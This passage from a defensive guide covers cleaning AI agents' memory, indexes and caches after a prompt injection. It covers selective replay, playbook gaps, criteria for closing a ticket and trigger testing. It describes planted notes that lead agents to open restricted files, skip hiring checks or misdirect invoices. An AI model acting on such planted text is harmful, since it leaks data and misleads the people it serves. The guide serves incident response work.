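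In the hiring example, suppose the agent's memory write drew on the CV and on the recruiter's message that interviews are on Tuesdays. The agent saved two entries, one about the staffing agency and one about Tuesdays. Both have the CV as a parent, so the software withdraws both. It then re-runs the write with only the recruiter's message, which restores only the Tuesday entry.

Replaying a write alone isn't always enough to repair it. If the planted text made the agent open a restricted file and the agent then summarised that file, removing the planted text from the summary's inputs still leaves the restricted file, which the agent would never have read without the attack. Uyar's method needs the fallback for such cases.

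#### What Uyar measured

Uyar compared six methods on eight chains of tasks, each with four sessions. The attack entered in the first session and the agent did ordinary work in the second. The repair followed. The third session tested whether the attack still worked, and the fourth tested whether the agent remembered useful facts. With openly worded attacks, the results were:

| Method | Attack success after repair | Useful state kept | Model calls after detection: retrieval memory | Model calls after detection: rolling summaries |
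|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 1 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Deleting the bad input | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Wiping memory | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Withdrawing descendants without replay | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Rollback | 0 | 0.75 | 17 | 17 |
| Selective replay | 0 | 0.75 | 9 | 17 |

Rollback and selective replay both stopped the attack and kept 0.75 of the useful state. On retrieval memory, selective replay needed 9 extra calls and rollback needed 17. An agent with no repair used 8, presumably to carry out the later sessions, so selective replay itself seems to have added about one call and rollback about nine.

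The software fell back to rollback every time on rolling summaries, so there was no saving. This may be because each summary builds on the previous one. If an early summary contains a planted line, every later summary is derived from it, and there is little clean material to preserve.

Deleting the bad input worked better against this attack than in the deletion studies described earlier. Uyar groups this baseline with methods that discard all carried-forward state, so it doesn't test removing one entry while leaving the content derived from it in place.

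Most of these runs used fixed rules in place of a language model to make the results reproducible. Uyar then ran two of the task chains with Qwen2.5-14B, three times each with the repair and three times each without it. The attack remained active in all six runs without the repair, but in all six runs with it, the attack stopped and the agent answered the follow-up correctly and remembered the useful fact.

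In the travel chain, a malicious reference file contained an instruction to consult a restricted file whenever someone asked about reimbursements. The agent saved the instruction as a note on how to work, and also saved a legitimate fact about a contractor's reimbursement tier. Without a repair, it kept opening the restricted file in later sessions. The software withdrew four entries and replayed two writes, without needing a rollback. The agent then went back to using the public travel policy and still remembered the contractor's tier.

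#### Where the method may fail

Uyar gives a short proof that the repaired memory no longer depends on the bad inputs. Uyar assumes that all influence between sessions passes through recorded entries, that provenance and the list of bad inputs are both complete, and that each write produces the same output from the same inputs. Any of these assumptions can fail in a live incident.

The experiment supplied the bad input, usually a single file, in advance. A real team has to find it, and may miss a second email with the same text. The agent had only two tools, for searching and reading documents, and couldn't change anything outside its memory. The preprint reports that live runs with summary memory were less stable, and that its more subtle attacks rarely persisted even without a repair. The results show that the method can work, but are weak evidence of how often it would succeed on a busy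 company assistant.

The replay method in *Forgetting Without Restarting* matched the result of a full reset while recomputing 133 tokens instead of 1,235. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes a method that traces dependencies and recomputes only the affected steps. The method improved immediate recovery and reduced costs, but the fault sometimes returned.

Re-running the writes matters because withdrawal alone can remove a lot of useful memory. The survey reports that in the deletion test by Ameur and colleagues described earlier, the agent's question-answering score fell from 27.8 to 13.8 out of 100 when it summarised whole sessions, but only from 31.8 to 30.7 when it summarised four turns at a time. They measured both drops before re-running any writes.

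A team can follow the procedure by hand if its software doesn't support it. The team should replay from saved inputs rather than fetch pages or emails again, since the live versions may have changed or still contain the attack. It should also disable tools that act on outside systems, as in the replays used for searching. Because language models' output varies between runs, someone should read the new entries before agents use them.

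### Different repairs for different objects

Withdrawing every descendant in the same way isn't always appropriate. A false belief should stay out of use for good, but the team will want a replacement for a customer profile that contains one false sentence. MemTX, the transactional memory system by Li and colleagues, chooses the repair according to the type of object:

| Descendant | What MemTX does |
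|---|---|
| A belief, such as "this order qualifies for a refund" | Revokes it permanently |
| A summary, profile, index entry or shared copy | Quarantines it until someone rebuilds it from the remaining sources |
| A reversible tool action | Records that the action needs reversing |
| An irreversible tool action | Logs it as a harm that has already escaped the system |

Suppose a support agent concludes from a corrupted lookup that an order qualifies for a refund. The agent saves this belief, includes it in the customer's profile and pays the refund. When someone revokes the belief, MemTX follows its provenance links and quarantines the profile. It also flags the payment, but doesn't get the money back.

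Li and colleagues checked about 5.5 million possible states of a simplified version of MemTX and found none in which a repair missed a recorded descendant. Earlier checks had exposed a real bug of this kind, which the team fixed. In their main tests, removing the cascading repair lowered task success by about 11 percentage points. They designed MemTX and the 146 test cases, and wrote most of the implementations of the competing systems, so an independent comparison might be less favourable.

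In MemTX's own tests, MemTX and all eight competing systems failed every case in one group, in which an agent copied private content into a shared summary and then acted on it. At least one model copied the content without declaring its source, so MemTX had no link to follow. A team using such a tool still needs to search for copies by content.

### Rebuilding indexes and caches

After the team cleans a document, a search index may still hold the old passage and its embedding, and a cache may hold an answer based on them. The order of repair matters because planted content can pass from the document to the index, and from the index to the cache.

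In the hiring example, the indexer and the weekly digest job copy text back and forth between the wiki and the document index. If the team cleans the wiki but leaves the index alone, the next digest can restore the planted line. If it rebuilds the index first, the indexer will copy the line from the uncleaned wiki. The team should therefore:

1. Keep the indexer and the digest job paused.
2. Clean the documents, records, memories and instruction files that people or agents edit directly.
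3. Delete the affected summaries and digests, then rebuild them from the cleaned sources.
4. Remove the old index entries and build new ones. If the index doesn't record which document each passage came from, rebuild the whole index.
5. Clear the caches last, so they can't refill from an index that still contains the planted text.
6. End any open sessions that loaded the old text, with memory writes still blocked.
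7. Restart the jobs one at a time and check what each one writes.

Some indexers never remove passages whose source has disappeared, so running one again would add the clean version and keep the poisoned one. The team should compare the number of passages before and after the rebuild, and search the index directly for the attacker's details.

Saved skills need the same treatment as summaries. The long-term memory survey describes a system that links each part of a skill to the past runs that support it. If someone deletes one of those runs, the system removes the skill from search until someone repairs it. If the software doesn't do this, the team should disable every skill that an affected session created or revised, then rebuild the useful ones from clean runs.

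### Actions that no store repair can undo

Each message, payment or disclosure that the team confirmed during scoping needs an owner and a remedy. The owner might replace a stolen password, contact an applicant who wrongly received or lost an interview, or ask the bank to return a payment. Some harms have no remedy, and the team should note this in the record.

Remedies can put the attacker's text back into a store. A correction email that quotes the false payment instructions leaves new copies in the sent folder and the recipient's mailbox. The email should give the correct instructions and refer to the false ones by date or message number. If the recipient needs the original wording to search their own systems, the team can send it in a file restricted to the recipient's security staff.

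## Deciding when the ticket may be closed

A team may close the ticket when it can account for every store the compromised turn could have changed, and a named person has accepted the risk from anything the team couldn't check. Published playbooks require less, and a team can follow some of them exactly and still close a prompt injection ticket without looking at the agent's memory.

### What published playbooks require

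CoSAI's framework, dated October 2025, includes a sample playbook for prompt injection. Once a detector has found an injection, the response depends on how the text reached the model:

| How the text arrived | Response |
|---|---|
| User input | Suspend the session and have a person review the prompt history |
| Retrieved web content | Filter, re-rank or remove the retrieved documents |
| The agent's configuration | Take the agent offline and start a security review |

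In all three cases, the remaining steps are to alert the security team and log the incident. No step involves checking a store. In the hiring example, a CV that the recruiter uploaded would count as user input, because CoSAI includes uploaded files in that category. The team would suspend the session and log the event, but the note about the staffing agency would stay in memory.

Elsewhere in the same document, CoSAI recommends resetting memory during containment for systems that have it. It also lists assessing memory manipulation among the forensic tasks and has two separate playbooks for attacks on memory. In both, the team isolates suspicious entries, has analysts examine them, and then deletes or relabels them. A responder who read the whole framework would probably check the agent's memory.

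During an incident, however, people tend to open the playbook that matches the alert, and the one for prompt injection has no memory check. The memory playbooks start only when a monitor flags a stored entry or an unusual retrieval, and they end immediately if the monitor finds nothing suspicious. A note that reads like an ordinary preference may never trigger that monitor, so the team could follow the injection playbook correctly without ever starting a memory playbook.

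CoSAI writes its sample playbooks in CACAO, a standard format that lets one playbook call another. A company can therefore fix this easily by adding a call to the memory playbook in all three branches of the injection playbook. The call should go straight to the step where analysts examine memory, so that the search doesn't depend on a detector. The company should also add a test at the end, because both memory playbooks finish once someone has cleaned the entries and logged the incident.

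OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) has a similar gap. For prompt injection, it recommends quarantining suspicious sessions. Its eradication steps cover model files, training data, software libraries and access controls, but not agent memory. Its recovery steps include testing the restored model's resistance to injection. Testing the model alone would give much the same result whether or not the planted note was still in memory.

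OWASP defines the blast radius more broadly to include production datasets and other AI systems that use the compromised system's output. A careful team could interpret that definition as covering memory. OWASP also presents the guide as an addition to a company's existing procedures rather than a complete set of steps.

The AWS methodology comes closer to a check of the stores. One of its seven groups of questions covers whether anyone accessed or tampered with data stores, knowledge bases, agents or plugins. But in its worked example, an intruder finds login details in a public code repository and uploads false data to a knowledge base. Investigators can find that intruder by looking for unauthorised access. After a prompt injection, the agent writes to the store through its own account, so the access looks normal.

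AWS also asks whether the application itself made unauthorised changes, which would catch some of these writes. The methodology doesn't mention agent memory or give a test for closing the incident. Newer AWS guidance covers memory and recommends a version history that investigators can replay when they suspect poisoning.

### Conditions for closing

None of these documents gives a complete test for closing this kind of incident. The following conditions fill the gap:

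| Condition | Evidence to attach to the ticket | What isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Every writable store has a result | The inventory, with each store marked as searched, repaired or ruled out, and the reason | A clean-looking memory page in the user's settings |
| The team has dealt with all descendants | A list of withdrawn and rebuilt entries, and a clean search after every background job has run again | Deleting the entry that led to the alert |
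| Likely trigger tasks run safely on a copy of the repaired stores | The requests, the entries retrieved and the results | A few days without complaints |
| Each outside effect has an owner and an outcome | Confirmation from the mail service, bank or other outside system | The agent's statement that it sent nothing |
| A named owner has accepted the remaining uncertainty | A signed statement with an end date | "No further evidence found" |

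Before ruling out a store because its log shows no write, the team should test the log by making a harmless write through each route, such as the memory tool, the extraction job and a shell command, and checking that every write appears. This shows only that logging works now, so the team also needs to confirm that nobody has changed the logging settings since the first exposure.

The team should do the final search after every background job has run at least once, because a job such as the hiring team's weekly digest could restore text from a missed copy. The team can start the job by hand instead of waiting a week.

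Some stores are outside the team's control. The worked example in Microsoft's playbook for prompt abuse (2026) involves an unapproved AI tool. Security staff may have no access to that tool's memory, so the employee who used it would have to check or delete the saved entries. If a vendor hosts the memory, the team can ask the vendor to search it. For incidents at a supplier, OWASP recommends asking for a written closure statement that summarises the fix and the remaining risk, and the same request makes sense here.

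#### Who signs for the remaining uncertainty

The person who signs should have the authority to accept the possible loss. An analyst on the incident team usually doesn't have that authority. OWASP suggests the head of information security for security risks, the chief information officer for operational risks and the general counsel for compliance risks.

The statement should identify what the team didn't check and what could happen as a result. In the hiring example, it might read:

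> We have not searched two laptops that went offline on 10 March. Either could hold a copy of the planted note, which could lead an agent to skip an applicant's checks. Until we search them, a recruiter will confirm every applicant's checks by hand. The head of recruitment accepts this risk until 30 April.

OWASP describes accepting a risk as an option when its impact and likelihood are both low. An unsearched store doesn't qualify if it feeds an agent that can pay suppliers. The team should search that store, wipe it, or take away the agent's payment tool before asking anyone to sign a risk acceptance.

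#### Testing requests that could trigger the planted text

Before a system returns to service, CoSAI recommends trying to reproduce the attack. This shows whether the team has closed the way in, but the original attack may still have left something in a store. To check for that, the team should give the repaired agent ordinary requests that the planted text would affect:

1. Set up two test copies of the agent with simulated tools. Give one the repaired stores and the other the stores as they were before the repair, taken from the evidence copies.
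2. Write requests that are likely to bring up the planted text. For the invoice note, ask the agent to send invoices to several clients, using different wording each time. Asking it only to draft them could miss the problem, as happened in Leong's tests.
3. Run the requests on the poisoned copy, with a new session and a fresh copy of the stores each time. If the attack never appears, the requests can't show whether the repair worked, and the team needs to write better ones.
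4. Run the same requests on the repaired copy. Check what the agent retrieved as well as what it did. If it retrieved a planted entry and ignored it, the repair has still failed.

One clean run isn't enough because, as Microsoft points out in its advice on AI incidents, the same prompt can produce a different result the next day. The team can use the results from the poisoned copy to decide how many runs it needs. If the attack appears in a share $a$ of the runs on that copy, a copy that is still poisoned has a $(1-a)^n$ chance of passing $n$ runs. For example, if the attack appears in 5 of 20 runs, $a$ is 25%, and the team would need 11 clean runs on the repaired copy to bring the chance of a false pass below 5%.

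Eleven is a minimum, because twenty runs give only a rough estimate of $a$ and a partial repair might leave behind a fragment that acts less often than the original text. Checking what the agent retrieves can reveal a fragment that didn't change the agent's behaviour in the test.

If the team doesn't know what the attacker wanted, it should test the tasks that could do the most damage, such as paying someone, sending confidential files, deleting records or granting access.

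### Why a quiet period proves little

It is tempting to skip these tests, wait a week or two, and close the ticket if nothing happens. To see how much this would show, suppose that planted text is still in memory and acts in a share $p$ of sessions. If the sessions are independent, the chance that $n$ sessions in a row are quiet is $(1-p)^n$. To bring that chance down to 5%, the team needs

$$n = \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

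quiet sessions. The answer depends heavily on $p$. The table uses three rates from MemoryDojo, for agents that already had about 50 sessions in memory, and one invented rate:

| Share of later sessions in which the text acts | Source of the rate | Quiet sessions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5.32% | Memora | 55 |
| 1.54% | Graphiti | 194 |
| 0.1% | Invented example | 2,995 |
| 0% | Letta | No number is enough |

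Letta's store may still have contained the planted text despite the 0% result, and a different model or a new kind of request might bring it out.

Sessions are rarely independent, because planted text often takes effect only when a particular topic comes up. If a company sends its invoices on the last day of the month, a planted note about invoices could do nothing for four weeks, however many other sessions the agent handles. A busy agent can handle 194 sessions in a week, so the formula may make a quiet week look more convincing than it is.

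The assumption was far off in the Graphiti results. The rates that Yang and colleagues report correspond to 40 successful attacks in 2,596 later sessions across 124 runs. If the successes had fallen at random, roughly a quarter of the runs would have had at least one, but only 16 did, or about 13%. The other 108 runs had none, even though Graphiti had stored the planted text in all of them. All the successful attacks came in tasks from the area that the text targeted, such as banking.

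Because the effect can also fade over time, the last sessions of a quiet period may be weaker evidence than the first ones.

A session can also seem quiet because nobody noticed a successful attack. If the company's monitoring catches half of the successful attacks, a true rate of 1.54% looks like 0.77%, and the team needs 388 quiet sessions instead of 194.

The chance that planted text remains also depends on how likely it was to be there at the start, so it isn't simply the 5%, even if all the assumptions hold. Suppose a team has searched and repaired its stores, and thinks there is a 30% chance it missed something. At Memora's rate, 55 quiet sessions would lower that to about 2%. A team that skipped the search might start at 80%, and the same 55 sessions would leave it at about 17%.

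Targeted tests are much more efficient. In MemSecBench, when memory held malicious content and a related task followed, the attacker's intended consequence occurred in about 60% of cases. At that rate, four relevant test runs provide more assurance than 55 arbitrary sessions at Memora's rate. Some models act on planted entries far less often, and a rate of 3% would require 99 runs. The team can still do that many in an afternoon on a test copy, without exposing a user to the risk.

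Teams should still monitor the agent closely after a repair, because a new incident would show that the repair failed.

### When fixing one session is enough

Some injections do end with the session. The team can close the ticket without searching other stores in any of these cases:

- **The agent keeps nothing.** A website's chatbot may start every session from the same fixed instructions, with no memory, no tools that can write and no job that reads its transcripts. Closing the session removes the attacker's text.
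- **Complete logs show that no write occurred.** The logs must cover the rest of the session as well as the compromised turn. They must also cover background jobs and any delayed write after the session closed.
- **Every write went to something that disappeared with the session.** A coding agent may work in a temporary container that the software deletes afterwards. This counts only if the agent couldn't reach a shared folder or outside system, and didn't save code to a shared repository.
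- **The text never reached the model.** If a filter removed the injection before the agent read the email, there was no compromised turn. The team should check the model's recorded input, because the filter may have removed one copy and missed another.

The team still has to block the source, deal with any outside effects and find the other sessions that read the same content. Even if one person's agent saved nothing, a colleague's agent with memory switched on may have saved the attacker's instruction.

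It is easy to misclassify an agent as unable to retain an attacker's text. For example, a customer-service chatbot may have no memory of its own, but if a weekly job turns its transcripts into help articles that the chatbot later searches, the attacker's text could return through an article. Neither a lack of built-in memory nor a refusal to follow the injection is enough to close the ticket.

Companies can work out before an incident which agents qualify. Someone reviews the agent's permissions and background jobs, then puts an unusual but harmless phrase in a document and has the agent read it. After the longest write delay has passed, they search the stores and the input to a new session for the phrase. If it appears, the agent doesn't qualify. Otherwise they should repeat the test several times, because a model that extracts memories may save a phrase in one run and drop it in another.

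### How much searching an incident deserves

A full search can take days, and not every incident justifies one. OWASP recommends scoring an incident from 1 to 4 on several kinds of impact and using the highest score as its overall severity, so an incident with a functional impact of 2 and a data impact of 4 is critical. For an injection that may have reached memory, the team should base the scores on what the planted text could do in later sessions, because counting only the harm so far would make an attack that hasn't taken effect yet look trivial.

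The team should always do the parts of the search that take little effort, such as looking for the attacker's address and comparing a small store with an earlier copy. Deciding whether to have people read a large store entry by entry is harder.

A rough calculation can help the team decide whether to read a store before closing the ticket. If someone spends 25 hours reading 1,500 entries, the search costs $2,500 at $100 an hour. Suppose the team thinks there is a 2% chance that the store holds planted text, and a 50% chance that any such text would cause harm before anyone noticed it. Reading the store then has about a 1% chance of preventing a loss, so it is worth the cost if the loss could exceed $250,000. A loss that large is unlikely for an agent that summarises meetings, but quite possible for one that pays suppliers.

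These probabilities are guesses, and the calculation assumes that readers would spot the planted text. It is more useful for deciding which stores to read first than for proving that a store doesn't need a search. If reading a store would take too much work, the team can wipe it or remove the tools that would let the agent do serious harm.

Promotional text usually needs less effort. Microsoft found recipe sites among the businesses trying to plant recommendations. If an assistant has saved a preference for one, the user can delete the entry, search for the site's name and stop there. A biased recommendation about health or finance could influence a serious decision, so it needs a wider search.

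Deadlines can also push a team to close the ticket too early. OWASP's example targets for a critical incident are to contain it within 15 minutes, eradicate it within 4 hours and restore service within 8. A team that needs 25 hours to read one store can't meet the eradication target. It can still restore a limited service on time by running the agent with memory off, and keep the ticket open while the search continues. Managers should measure time to restore service separately from time to close the ticket.

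### Changes to make before memory is switched back on

If the team restores memory with the same settings, the next injection can get in the same way. Four changes deserve priority.

Microsoft advises saving a memory only when it reflects what the user legitimately intended. Microsoft 365 Copilot is designed to check every explicit memory write against the user's intent. Automatic writes need a check too, and the newer AWS guidance calls for validating every route into memory, including tool outputs, messages between agents and the merging of older entries.

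Asking the user to approve a write can help, but the tests by Dash and colleagues showed that a "yes" in the chat is weak protection. The software should show the exact entry and its source in a separate window. If it asks about every entry, people will soon approve them without reading, so it should ask only about entries that could do real damage, such as those that name a payment account, add a recipient or change a permission.

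Each entry should have a provenance record of everything in the model's context when the model wrote it. AWS also recommends an append-only version history. These records won't stop an attack, but they will let the team search far fewer stores next time and use selective replay instead of rollback.

**Expiry.** Microsoft warns that a memory that was safe when the agent saved it can become stale or misleading, and recommends checking its relevance and freshness again before use. A company might delete entries based on outside content after 30 days unless the user confirms them. But if each new entry gets a full 30 days, the expiry date is easy to defeat. In the invoice example, the agent's second note would outlive the first, and a third could outlive the second. A derived entry should expire no later than the first of its sources to expire. The software should keep expired entries in a history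 that agents can't read, so that investigators don't lose evidence.

An entry planted in one user's memory shouldn't reach another user's sessions. Microsoft advises enforcing this separation outside the model, because an instruction in the prompt isn't a reliable barrier. AWS recommends dividing memory further, so that each user or agent can reach only the parts its task requires. Separation limits the spread of an attack but doesn't protect the user whose agent read the malicious email.

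A larger redesign could keep most outside text away from the part of the agent that saves memories. *AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that hands each tool call to a separate worker with its own context, which reads the email or web page and returns only values in a fixed format, such as a date or an amount. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, attacks succeeded 2.19% of the time with this separation alone and 0.78% with further checks. The full system completed 64.36% of ordinary tasks, compared with 63.54% for an agent without defences.

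These tests measured attacks on the task in progress and didn't examine what the agent kept for later sessions. The design should help there too, because software that saves the main agent's history would no longer save the whole email. But a false amount can still pass through a field meant for amounts, and a free-text field could carry an instruction.

CoSAI recommends restoring service gradually, with approval from managers at important points. For memory, the team could first let the agent read the repaired stores while writes stay blocked, then allow writes for a small group of users. If the new entries from that group look normal after a few days, the team can allow writes for everyone else.

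### When to reopen the ticket

The ticket should list the events that would reopen it, so that the decision doesn't depend on who is on duty. The team should reopen it if:

- the attacker's address, links or distinctive wording turn up in a store or in the input to a new session
- the agent repeats the unwanted action, including for a different user
- somebody finds a store that the compromised turn could have changed but that isn't in the inventory
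- a log that the team used to rule out a store turns out to be incomplete
- another session turns out to have read the malicious content before the recorded first exposure
- someone restores a backup from the affected period, or an unsearched laptop comes back online
- the end date on the signed statement passes and nobody has checked the remaining stores or renewed the acceptance.

The team should repeat the trigger tests when the company changes the model, the memory software or the agent's tools, and reopen the ticket if a test fails. A planted entry that one model ignored may influence its replacement, and a new retrieval method may return entries that the old one never did. A new tool can also increase the harm a planted entry could do. If the hiring agent gains the power to approve contracts, for example, the company faces a larger risk than the one the head of recruitment accepted.

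To make this possible, the team should save the search terms, the trigger requests and the list of ruled-out stores with the closed ticket, in a restricted folder that no agent reads. It can schedule the search to run automatically, for example weekly. The company should keep the logs and evidence copies for at least as long as the slowest of these events might take. If the affected backups last a year, a team that deletes its evidence after 30 days could find the same planted note again eleven months later and have no record of where it came from.
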